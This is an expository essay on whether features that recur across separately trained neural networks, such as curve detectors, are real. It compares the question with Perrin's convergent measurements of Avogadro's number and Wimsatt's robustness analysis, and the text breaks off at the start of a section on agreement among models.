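# Convergence Arguments for Real Entities, Applied to Features in Neural Networks

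## The claim that features found in many networks are real

Researchers who look inside separately trained neural networks often find what seem to be the same internal components. For instance, image classifiers with quite different designs contain units that respond to curves. Some researchers take this recurrence as a sign that the components, which they call features, are real and not by-products of the tools that found them. The physicist Jean Perrin used similar reasoning in a famous argument for the existence of molecules. His evidence was that thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) gave about the same answer. The philosopher William Wimsatt later called this kind of agreement *robustness* and made it a general test of what is real. Whether the reasoning applies to neural networks depends on what a feature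 is and what it means to call one real.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the products and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers in this new list are the layer's *activations* for that input, and each position in the list is a *neuron*. Many networks also change negative totals to zero, so a neuron can stay at zero for most inputs and "fire" for a few.

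Neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is one of the best-studied neurons. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues concluded in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that it detects curves of one orientation. It fires in about 11% of cases. Many of the images that excite it most are pictures of clocks, so anyone who looked only at those images might well call it a clock detector. The researchers therefore traced which parts of each image drove the neuron, and found that the curves did. They also drew artificial curves, some of which pushed the neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one had excited the neuron. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average output. That leaves a lot of weak firing, which the researchers attributed to labelling errors and noisy images. Nobody designed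 the network's curve detectors; they formed during training that rewarded it only for naming the right category.

A single neuron isn't always the right unit to study, though. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes another neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. One popular explanation, *superposition*, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. If so, the unit to look for is a *direction*, which is a fixed set of weights for adding up the activations of a layer's neurons. For example, a direction in a layer of two neurons might have the weights (0.6, 0.8). An image that gives activations of 3 and 4 has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along that direction. An image that gives 5 and 0 has a strength of only 3,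 although it activates the first neuron more. A single neuron is the special case where that neuron's weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The recipes don't come with the network, so researchers have to find them. A popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

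Here each d is a direction, each f(x) is the strength of that direction for the given input, and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between x and its rewriting, plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero for any one input. Each direction on the finished list is a candidate feature. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers of the same classifier. The known curve neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, and several of the SAE's directions were curve detectors that fell into those gaps and had not been found in any single neuron.

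Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a neuron, a direction, an entry on an SAE's list, and a node in a *circuit* (a set of linked parts that together do some job). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points to a confusion in all four uses. Sometimes "feature" means the part of the network that represents something, which philosophers call the *vehicle*, and sometimes it means what the vehicle represents, the *content*. For example, neuron 3b:379 is a vehicle and curves are its content. A feature, then, is a property of inputs that researchers take a network to represent and usually identify with a neuron or a direction. The distinction matters because someone can identify the vehicle correctly but be wrong about its content.

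### The universality claim

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks, which Olah and his co-authors themselves called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third claim is *universality*. To support it, they showed curve detectors in four image networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They showed the same for high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a different collection of photographs.

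They called this evidence anecdotal and raised a good objection to earlier studies, which had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated. A detector of fur texture and a detector of whole dog bodies are different features, but they would also be highly correlated because fur and dogs tend to appear in the same pictures. To establish universality, someone would have to work out what a feature is in one network and then show that the same feature, not just a correlated one, forms in the others.

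Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the claim, which differ in how much recurs across networks. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim that common principles govern what networks learn, but each network implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

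Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on problems from group theory, the simplest of which is clock arithmetic: adding numbers on a dial with, say, 113 hours. On their analysis, a network solves this by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles, and reading off the answer. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the full dial winds round the circle. Many values of k work, and a network typically uses a handful. The networks they examined all used this general method or its equivalent for other groups. But which versions of it a network used (in clock arithmetic, which values of k) varied a good deal, even between networks that differed only in their *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the other random choices of a training run. Because the method recurred with different features, the researchers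 counted the results as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Usage has since changed a little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, take the strong form to be the claim that whole internal representations converge on a single shared one, and find it less well supported than the weak form. They count recurring features, such as curve detectors, as evidence for the weak form, but on the older definitions the strong form predicts features that recur everywhere. It is safer to ask exactly what recurs for each candidate. If only the method of adding angles recurs, the agreement among networks may be evidence about angles, but it is not evidence for k = 7.

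### What "real" could mean

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether to believe in the unobservable things that successful theories describe. A *realist* about electrons believes that electrons exist. An *instrumentalist* holds only that electron theory is an excellent tool for predicting and controlling what people can observe. The same choice comes up for features. Suppose a researcher increases the activation along some direction and the network's output changes as the researcher predicted. The realist attributes the change to a component that already existed in the network, while the instrumentalist concludes only that adjusting activation along that direction is a useful way to control the output.

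Realists and instrumentalists can interpret one of the results in Gorton's study differently. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, two single-curve detectors and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the double detector was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty. The double detector shrank and the single ones grew. A realist will say that the better settings came closer to the features that are really there. An instrumentalist will say that the list of features depends on a setting the analyst chose, as one would expect if the list were the analyst's product.

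Both attitudes have defenders among people who write about interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a valid explanation of a network to name entities that are real, as far as anyone can tell. It grants that no clear test for this may exist, and falls back on a version of the "no miracles" argument, the old realist thought that a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it mentions weren't there. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts at all, and would judge a breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. (This isn't quite instrumentalism. They also deny that higher-level mechanisms are any less real than lower-level ones.)

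Realists still have to say what they mean by "the feature is real". They can mean that it is a part of the network, a regularity in the data, or a property of the world. An invented example shows how these can differ. A picture agency stamps its logo in the corner of every photograph it sells. A network learns to name animals from a training set in which most of the horse photographs come from that agency. A researcher then finds a direction that is active on most of the horse pictures and labels it "horse", but it actually responds to the logo.

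A feature is real in this first sense if the network computes with its direction, whatever the feature's correct label. To test this, we can remove the direction from the activations and see whether the network's score for "horse" drops. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a feature, which must be causally relevant to the concept in question as well as predictive of it. Some directions may fail the test. Activations can carry traces of patterns that the later layers never use, and an SAE may include a direction for one of those because it is trained to reconstruct the activations.

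The second question can be answered without looking inside the network. Counting the photographs would confirm that the logo and the horses do go together, so the feature corresponds to a real regularity in the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that if the structure inside trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, people who study networks may be studying the data and the processes that generated it.

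But this feature doesn't pick out any kind of thing that exists apart from the photographs and the networks. The direction stays inactive when the network is shown a photograph of a horse without the logo. The logo itself exists, but somebody added it to the pictures, and it is linked to horses only by the accident of who supplied them. The curve detector, by contrast, has a fair claim to be real in all three senses, since objects had curved edges before anyone photographed them. The most ambitious claims about universality concern this third sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions the idea of *natural abstractions*, concepts so favoured by the natural world that any cognitive system would gravitate towards them.

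### The convergence argument

The case for realism from recurring features has three premises.

1. **Agreement.** Separately trained networks contain the same features.
2. **Independence.** They reached those features by independent routes.
3. **Attribution.** The best explanation of agreement by independent routes is that the features are real.

These premises support the conclusion that the features are real, but do not prove it. Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the argument is about as strong as the weakest of them.

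The logo example shows the easiest mistake to make with this argument, which is to collect evidence for one sense of "real" and state the conclusion in another. If a hundred networks learn from the agency's photographs, each with a different seed, all of them will very likely develop a logo detector. The networks are independent in that they started from different weights, which is evidence against the feature being a fluke of one starting point. But they all learned from the same photographs, which are enough to explain the agreement. The conclusion is true if "real" in the third premise means "a regularity in the data", but false if it means "a property of the world", so that the agreement confirms the label "horse". Training another thousand networks on the same photographs with new seeds would not change this.

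Whether features recur across networks affects how interpretability researchers should spend their time. Olah and colleagues compare their work to cell biology, and ask whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had a completely different set of organelles. If strong universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across networks. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few networks of special importance to society, and hope that those stop changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues similarly conclude that universality would let researchers work out the details in small networks and apply what they learn to large ones. Without it, researchers would do better to develop automated methods that work on large networks directly.

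Which sense of "real" matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to remove the logo shortcut from one network needs the direction to be part of that network, and can ignore what other networks contain. Somebody who hopes to learn about vision in general needs evidence from beyond that network. For example, Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found high-low frequency detectors in image networks, and some neuroscientists told them that brains might contain the same thing. Olah and colleagues wrote that if biologists went on to find a feature that had been predicted from artificial networks, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Such a match would also be hard to explain by a shared set of photographs.

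## Perrin's argument from thirteen measurements of Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a *mole* of a substance, the amount whose mass in grams equals its molecular weight (32 grams for oxygen). The modern value of N is 6.022 × 10²³ for every substance. A mole of gas at 0 °C and normal pressure fills about 22,400 cubic centimetres, so N is also the number of molecules in that volume of gas. Around 1900, nobody had seen a molecule, and some able scientists doubted that molecules existed.

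### Why atoms were in doubt

Chemists had good reasons to favor the idea of atoms. Elements combine in fixed proportions, often in ratios of small whole numbers, as they would if they came in units. But these facts show only that an oxygen atom must be about sixteen times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, not what either one weighs. Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, quote a 1926 remark by Perrin that if all atoms became a thousand times smaller, or even infinitely small, every law of chemistry would stay the same. Somebody who believed that matter was continuous could therefore use all the same formulas.

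Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, first published in French in 1913, calculates Avogadro's number, N, from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. The viscosity of a gas gives the distance a molecule travels between collisions, and from that the total surface area of the molecules in a mole. Their total volume follows from how far the compressed gas departs from the simple gas laws. For spheres, volume divided by surface area is one sixth of the diameter, so the two totals give the size of a molecule, and from that the number of molecules. In argon the molecules of a mole take up 7.5 cubic centimetres, and each is 2.85 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres across, which makes N about 62 × 10²². Oxygen gave 40 × 10²² and nitrogen 45 × 10²², but the method assumes spherical molecules, and theirs aren't really spheres. Perrin put the probable error of the method at roughly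 30%.

This theory had trouble matching experiments, however. One of its basic principles was *equipartition*, the claim that energy divides equally, on average, among all the independent ways molecules can move. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes the difficulty in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008). A gas takes more heat to warm at constant pressure than at constant volume. If equipartition holds and molecules are smooth and hard, the ratio of these two amounts of heat should be 1.67, but the measured ratio was 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, concluded in 1860 that the mismatch "overturns the whole hypothesis". The doubters' main alternative, energetics, also had hidden quantities, so they weren't simply refusing to believe in things they couldn't see.

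In 1901 Perrin thought the case was weak. The theory explained the known behaviour of gases, but physicists had designed it to do that, as Coko points out in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. In *Atoms* Perrin complained of "the many hypotheses it involves", and added that the theory would be much more credible if entirely independent routes led to the same values.

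### Grains as large molecules

One such route started with Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that small particles in water never come to rest. They rise as well as sink, and smaller particles move more vigorously. The molecular explanation is that water molecules strike each particle from all sides, and the impacts on a very small particle don't quite cancel out. Perrin reasoned that such a particle should behave like a very large molecule, with the same average kinetic energy as the molecules around it. If so, a cloud of particles in water should thin out with height, as the atmosphere does.

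He tested this with tiny balls of gamboge, a yellow resin. Take a thin horizontal slice of the liquid. The grains are more crowded below the slice than above it, so they push up on it harder than they push down. If the gas laws apply to grains, n grains per unit of volume exert a pressure of nRT/N, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. In a steady state, the difference in pressure across the slice must support the weight of the grains in it. Adding up the slices from the bottom to a height h gives

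ln(n₀/n) = (N/RT) × w × h

n₀ is the concentration of grains at the bottom, n is the concentration at height h, and w is the effective weight of one grain (its weight minus the weight of the water it displaces). Perrin could measure everything in this equation except N.

A comparison with air illustrates the method. The encyclopedia entry *Jean Baptiste Perrin* notes that the concentration of oxygen halves with every 5 kilometres of altitude. Suppose that the concentration of some grains halves with every 5 thousandths of a millimetre, a distance a billion times shorter, and that each grain has an effective mass of 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams. (Both figures for the grains are invented.) At the same temperature, each grain must have a billion times the effective weight of an oxygen molecule. An oxygen molecule therefore has a mass of 5.2 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 6.2 × 10²³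 molecules. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite, and all the grains would lie on the bottom.

By October 1908 Perrin had done three series of experiments with grains of different sizes, using about 13,000 grains in all, and arrived at 70.5 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. He thought the experiments could have produced any value from zero to infinity. The hard part was weighing a grain. He relied on Stokes' law, which relates the radius of a small ball to the speed at which it sinks through a fluid. Critics doubted that the law held for anything so small. According to an editorial note in the Einstein Papers, Perrin then checked the law for his own grains.

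Albert Einstein had meanwhile worked out how far a grain should wander. His formula of 1905 is

mean x² = RTt / (3πηaN)

where x is how far the grain has moved along one direction after a time t, η is the viscosity of the liquid, and a is the grain's radius. The typical distance grows with the square root of the time, because a grain that moves at random keeps undoing part of its progress. For a grain half a thousandth of a millimetre in radius, in water at room temperature, the modern value of N gives a displacement of about 5 thousandths of a millimetre in half a minute. If N were a hundred times larger, the grain would move a tenth as far.

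The first attempts to confirm the formula failed. Victor Henri filmed the movement in Paris in 1908 and concluded that the formula didn't apply to his grains. His result left open the view, popular among French physicists, that electric forces helped drive the motion. Perrin suspected at first that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He and his students tried the formula anyway, using grains of known size from the height experiments, and about 3,000 displacement measurements also gave 70.5 × 10²².

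### Counting helium atoms

Radioactivity offered a much more direct way to find N, and Perrin gives enough data in *Atoms* to repeat the calculation. Radium emits *alpha particles*, which are electrically charged helium atoms. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them one at a time in a chamber of low-pressure gas, where each particle set off a small discharge that made an instrument's needle jerk. Counting the particles' flashes on a phosphorescent screen gave the same totals. A gram of radium by itself emits 34 billion particles a second, or about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ a year.

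Other measurements showed how much helium gas this comes to. A gram of radium, together with the substances it decays into, produces 156 cubic millimetres a year, of which Perrin attributed 39 to the radium alone. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much. So

N ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ × 574,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³

This calculation assumes that the count is right, that each particle counted becomes one helium atom, and that the chemists collected all the helium without contamination, which Perrin admitted was difficult. It does not use grains, viscosity or equipartition.

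### The thirteen values

*Atoms* ends with a table of thirteen values of N. The table below gives them with some of the main assumptions behind each.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²²) | Some of what the value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | kinetic theory; spherical molecules |
| Brownian grains: thinning with height | 68.3 | equipartition; Stokes' law |
| Brownian grains: displacement | 68.8 | equipartition; Stokes' law |
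| Brownian grains: rotation | 65 | equipartition; a similar law of friction for spinning balls |
| Brownian grains: diffusion | 69 | equipartition; Stokes' law |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 75 | random variations in density |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (marked doubtful) | scattering of sunlight by molecules |
| Light from a hot cavity (black-body radiation) | 64 | Max Planck's law of radiation |
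| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 | Stokes' law; electrolysis |
| Radioactivity: charge of alpha particles | 62.5 | particle count; electrolysis |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 | particle count |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 | particle count; rate of decay |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 60 | particle count; particle speeds |

The values run from 60 to 75 and average 66, while the modern value in the same units is 60.2. This agreement is remarkable, since nobody could have guessed N to within a factor of a thousand just by looking at a glass of water. But eleven of the thirteen values are too high, and the average is nearly 10% too high. The agreement was therefore much better evidence for the rough size of N than for its second digit.

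The thirteen measurements were not fully independent. Five of them use Stokes' law or something like it, and four of those five also use equipartition. The four values from Brownian movement differ from one another by at most 4 × 10²², but each is at least 4.8 × 10²² above the modern value, as one would expect if they shared an error. For instance, if Perrin had underestimated the radius of his grains, all four values would have come out too high, though by different amounts.

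The radioactivity values share a different weakness. The calculations from helium, lost radium and energy all use the figure of 34 billion particles a second, and the one from charge uses the same counting method. If that method had given counts 10% too high, all four values would have been about 10% too high.

Still, a mistake about Stokes' law could not have affected the helium calculation, nor could a miscount of alpha particles have changed how gamboge grains settle in water. Black-body radiation adds a third kind of evidence through Planck's law, which describes how light from a hot cavity is spread over different wavelengths and departs from equipartition at short ones. This route isn't entirely separate, because the law contains the ratio R/N, which also appears in both of the formulas for grains. The thirteen values were only partly independent, and amounted to perhaps five or six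 separate lines of evidence.

The investigators might also have influenced each other. When Perrin first compared his result with others in 1908, work on the charge of the electron had placed N between 43 and 96 × 10²², radiation theory had given 61 and 77, and Rutherford's work on radioactivity had given a range from 62 to 77. According to Coko, Perrin thought it lucky that most of these researchers had worked at the same time as him without knowing each other's results, so that nobody could have adjusted a figure to bring it closer to the rest. He couldn't have claimed this for the displacement experiments, because his own group did them with grains it had used before, when it already knew what value to hope for.

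### What the agreement proved

Perrin concluded that the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". Most of the remaining sceptics accepted his conclusion. Philosophers still disagree about why his argument was good and exactly what it was an argument for.

Wesley Salmon interpreted Perrin's argument as an argument to a common cause, drawing on Hans Reichenbach's principle about improbable coincidences. Radium and gamboge grains have no obvious connection, so it would be very odd for both to lead to the same number by accident, and molecules explain why they do. Nancy Cartwright built on this interpretation, but called the argument an inference to the *most probable cause*. She trusts explanations that cite a cause, because experimenters can test for causes, and is much more suspicious of explanations that rest on a theory's general laws. On her reading,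 Perrin's evidence can justify belief in molecules without justifying belief in all of kinetic theory.

To show that molecules are the probable cause of Brownian movement, someone has to rule out the other possible causes. Peter Achinstein's version of the argument, as Chen and Hricko set it out, starts with this step and then adds that the experimental results are very probable if molecules exist. Much of the elimination was done before Perrin started, and he reviews it in *Atoms*. The movement is the same at night in the country as on a table shaken by traffic, so vibration doesn't cause it. Currents in the water would carry neighbouring grains along together, but two grains move independently even when they are less than a grain's width apart. Changing the colour of the light, or making it much dimmer, has no effect. The motion also continues in droplets that have been sealed inside quartz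 for thousands of years, so it doesn't run down.

Stathis Psillos gives a probabilistic version of the argument that shows why this elimination matters. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the agreement is a thousand times more likely if molecules exist than if they don't. Someone who started out giving molecules a 10% chance should now give them about 99%, but someone who started at one in a million should only go up to about 0.1%. The experiments that ruled out traffic and currents helped make such a low starting point unreasonable.

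Coko thinks that most of these accounts leave out how the argument developed. *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* (Coko, 2019) presents it as a "no-coincidence" argument with two conclusions. If procedures with different assumptions gave nearly the same number, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the number to be wrong, and also for the assumptions to be badly mistaken. Perrin needed the second conclusion as much as the first. Nobody could be sure beforehand that grains of gamboge obeyed the gas laws, so the height experiments couldn't have settled the matter by themselves. Perrin said he measured the rotation of grains to test the assumptions behind Einstein's equation, including equipartition, rather than to get another value of N.

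Chen and Hricko accept much less. They argue that Perrin showed that matter consists of discrete particles too small to see, that a mole of any substance contains the same number of them, and hence how much they weigh. They reason that discreteness and countability go together, so an experiment that can establish how many of something there are in a given quantity is good evidence that the things exist. It isn't evidence for everything else the theory attributed to them. Perrin's book describes the atoms of an element as identical and indivisible, and both claims turned out to be false. Similarly, a researcher can find a direction that a network really uses and give it the wrong label.

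This modest conclusion is in some tension with the evidence for it. Chen and Hricko treat the equations of kinetic theory as instruments for measuring N that a successful measurement doesn't confirm. But if the height formula were badly wrong about grains, the number it gave wouldn't be a count of anything. So trusting the count seems to require trusting at least the part of the theory that connects grains with molecules, which is roughly Coko's second conclusion.

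Van Fraassen rejects the idea that Perrin set out to prove that molecules exist. He compares measuring N with measuring mass. A physicist can find the ratio of two masses by hanging them from a pulley and timing their fall, but this counts as measuring mass only if Newton's laws apply to the apparatus. In the same way, the thinning of grains with height measures N only if grains and water behave as kinetic theory requires, so it would be odd to present the result to a sceptic as independent evidence for the theory. On van Fraassen's view, every important quantity in a scientific theory must be measurable with the help of the theory itself, and different measurements of it must agree. He calls this *empirical grounding*. Perrin supplied it for the kinetic theory, which had lacked it for decades.

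Van Fraassen also cites Perrin's own observation that anyone could eliminate N from his thirteen equations and be left with twelve containing only observable quantities. For example, someone who had measured the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron could predict how fast microscopic balls would diffuse through water, without referring to molecules. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin mostly modeled molecules as hard elastic balls, although physicists already had reason to think they were not.

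Alan Chalmers's treatment of the case suggests an answer to that last point. He agrees that the kinetic theory was, strictly speaking, false, but recommends dividing a theory into separate claims and asking which of them the evidence supports. He argues that many of the kinetic theory's claims were roughly correct, since such varied evidence would otherwise be quite unlikely to match its predictions. On this approach, we can reject the claim that molecules are hard elastic balls and still accept that molecules exist.

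The comparison with mass also works better for some of the thirteen determinations than for others. The height formula depends heavily on kinetic theory, while the helium calculation needs hardly any of it. The helium calculation does assume that the gas consists of the particles that made the needle jerk, but that is much weaker than assuming equipartition or elastic collisions. Van Fraassen also allows that the measurements could have disagreed, whatever theory the physicists used to interpret them. A realist can fairly ask why they agreed, and replying that the theory is empirically grounded only restates that they did.

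Robert Hudson is also a realist about molecules, but he doesn't think the agreement between Perrin's measurements justifies that realism. In his view, reasoning from agreement is uninformative at best, and at worst it lends support to assumptions that don't deserve any. He thinks Perrin trusted one method, measuring how grains thin out with height, and used it to *calibrate* the others. For Hudson, belief in molecules is justified because atomists kept developing their picture of matter and confirming the new parts, while believers in continuous matter had no comparable success.

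Perrin preferred the height method and described it as capable of unlimited precision, but it was a poor standard. Its value in the final table is 13% too high, whereas the gas-viscosity value, to which Perrin gave a probable error of 30%, is only 3% off. Adjusting the other values to match the height method's would have made most of them less accurate. Hudson's warning about shared assumptions applies to the four Brownian values, which would look more accurate than they are to someone who saw only those four. Comparing them with the values from radium and black-body radiation corrected that impression.

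### What made the case strong

Much of the argument's strength came from the methods agreeing on a number. If they had agreed only that matter is grainy, a sceptic could have replied that there were just two possible answers, so several methods could easily have reached the same one by luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for agreement on a number that could have been almost anything. It is also easier to judge how close the agreement is when the results are numbers. In Perrin's list, for example, 75 fits less well than 64. It is harder to judge how closely curve detectors in two networks resemble each other.

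The phenomena were also very different from each other. A hundred more experiments with gamboge would have made Perrin surer of how gamboge behaves, but any mistake in treating its grains as large molecules would have affected every one of them. The determinations from radium and from the light of a furnace didn't depend on that assumption. Coko also mentions the number of determinations, the quality of some of them, and that no clearly discordant result remained. These helped, but they would have counted for much less if every determination had come from the same kind of experiment.

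Finally, each method came with an explicit theory of how the observations depended on N, so a reader a century later can still work out which errors would affect several of the values at once. When Henri's films disagreed with Einstein's formula, physicists could tell from the formula that they should check the grain size, the liquid's viscosity, the measured displacements, and the assumptions connecting them. Perrin already had grains of known size, so he could repeat the test with one of the main uncertainties removed.

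## Wimsatt's robustness as a test of what is real

Scientists reasoned from agreement long before Perrin did, often about more ordinary things than molecules. William Wimsatt noticed that they rarely discussed the practice outside footnotes and passing remarks. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described it as a general procedure and gave a mathematical reason for trusting it. He took the word "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins and much of the theory from the psychologist Donald Campbell.

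### The procedure

What Wimsatt calls *robustness analysis* has four steps:

1. Analyse several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same in their results.
3. Find out how far this sameness extends, and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain any relevant cases where the results differ.

Whatever stays the same is *robust*. An ordinary table easily passes this test because we find its edge in roughly the same place by looking, by touching, and by knocking until it stops sounding like wood. Very few illusions could affect sight, touch and hearing in the same way. A straight stick half under water shows why the fourth step matters. It looks bent but feels straight, and we trust touch over sight because we can explain how water bends light.

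Wimsatt finds the same idea in a distinction that Galileo, Descartes and Locke drew between two kinds of quality. They held that shape and size belong to the object itself, whereas colour depends on the perceiver. We can both see and feel an object's shape and size, but we can only see its colour.

The procedure also applies to things nobody can see or touch. Wimsatt's example is a study by Martha McClintock of 135 women in college dormitories. She reported that over several months their menstrual cycles fell into 17 synchronised groups, each made up of the women who spent the most time together. Someone could therefore identify a group either from the timing of its members' cycles or from their friendships. Later researchers mostly failed to find such synchrony, so these groups may have been much less robust than they looked in 1981.

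A researcher who finds curve detectors in four image networks has completed only the first two of Wimsatt's steps. The third is to find out which architectures, tasks and image datasets produce them, and the fourth is to explain any cases where they are missing.

### Why independent routes help

Wimsatt's mathematical argument compares two ways of organising fallible reasoning. Suppose an argument has m steps in a row, and each step has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that every step is right is (1 − p)ᵐ. With 20 steps and a 5% chance of error at each, this is about 36%. Wimsatt points out that a long argument is therefore weaker than its weakest link, since any of the other links could fail too.

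Now suppose m independent routes lead to the same conclusion, and each fails with probability p. The probability that they all fail is pᵐ. For three routes that each fail 20% of the time, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so together they are safer than a single route that fails 5% of the time. Adding two more routes that each fail 20% of the time would reduce the risk to about 0.03%.

This formula gives the chance, before anyone has seen the results, that every route will fail. It doesn't give the chance that a conclusion is wrong once the routes have agreed on it, which depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. Methods that measure a number, as Perrin's did, will rarely give the same wrong number by chance, but two yes-or-no methods that are both wrong will always agree.

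The chance that the conclusion is wrong also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. Take three independent yes-or-no tests for some object, each wrong 20% of the time, and suppose all three are positive. If the object had a 50% chance of existing before the tests, the chance that it doesn't exist is now about 1.5%. If it had only a 10% chance, the chance that it doesn't exist is about 12%, or fifteen times the 0.8% that the formula seems to give. The tests also have to be better than guessing. If each were wrong 60% of the time, three positive results would be evidence against the object.

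The multiplication works only if the routes fail independently. If some shared weakness causes all of them to fail 5% of the time, the chance that they all fail together is at least 5%, however many routes we add.

### When agreement is too easy

Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees will agree whatever the temperature. To rule out this sort of agreement, Wimsatt uses two tests that Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 for psychological measurements. *Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results, and Wimsatt counts it as a form of robustness. *Discriminant validity* means that measurements of different traits give different results, as they should if the methods respond to the traits at all.

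Suppose a psychologist measures people's sociability and diligence, using both a questionnaire and ratings by colleagues. The two sets of sociability scores correlate at 0.5 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), which is decent convergence. But the questionnaire scores for sociability and diligence correlate at 0.7, so the questionnaire seems to measure mostly how favourably people describe themselves. Wimsatt calls this *method bias* and treats it as a failure of independence, since the scores correlate only because they share a method.

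Olah and colleagues warned that fur detectors and dog detectors are highly correlated but different, which is a point about discriminant validity. A researcher who thinks two curve detectors match should also check that each matches the other better than it matches detectors of circles, edges or anything else that tends to appear in the same pictures. This standard is demanding; according to Wimsatt, Campbell and Fiske thought that very few of the traits and other constructs in social science did well on tests of both convergent and discriminant validity.

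### Detecting a thing and deriving a result

Wimsatt's procedure covers any kind of agreement, including agreement among theories. Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, separates two kinds of robustness and defends only the first as a reason to believe that something is real. The first, *multiple accessibility*, means that something can be detected in several ways. For example, researchers can detect that the climate has warmed from air temperatures, ocean temperatures, melting ice and rising seas. The second, *derivational robustness*, means that different models give similar results. Researchers have to derive predictions of future warming from models, so they can only check whether different models agree.

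Robustness comes in degrees, so Wimsatt's test seems to imply that things become more real as people find more ways of detecting them. Physicists have many more ways of detecting electrons now than they had in 1900, but few people would say that electrons have become more real. Eronen avoids this implication by treating robustness as a source of justification. On his account, a scientific community is justified in believing in something to the degree that it can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it in explanations, in a variety of independent ways. Robustness is enough to justify belief, but it isn't necessary. Something may be real even if nobody has found a second way of detecting it.

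In his best example, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded the activity of single cells in the retinas of cats in the 1960s. Out of hundreds, they identified only three that responded slowly and fired more and more as the light got brighter. No other method had revealed such cells, and no theory accounted for them. Barlow and Levick thought it "obviously risky" to treat them as a separate type.

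Decades later, a different line of research led to the discovery of rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment. They respond to light even when signals from the rods and cones are blocked, and make up about 1% to 3% of the cells that carry signals from the retina to the brain. Researchers can now stain them for the pigment, record their activity, or disable the relevant genes. The cells also help explain how the body keeps track of day and night. Eronen concludes that these are very likely the cells that Barlow and Levick found. They were just as real in the 1960s, but nobody then had much justification for believing in them.

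Levins was interested in deriving results from models. Populations of animals are too complicated to describe exactly, so biologists use models with assumptions they know to be false. Levins suggested treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

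In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, members of two groups are placed at random on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even when everyone was content with a third of their neighbours being from their own group, the board ended up divided into separate neighbourhoods. A modeller can test whether this result is robust by changing the size of the board or the number of people. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, a review of the debate, explain that the modeller can conclude that the result holds for real cities only with some reason to believe that the correct model of a city is among the models tried, and there may be no such reason.

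### Whether agreement among models is evidence

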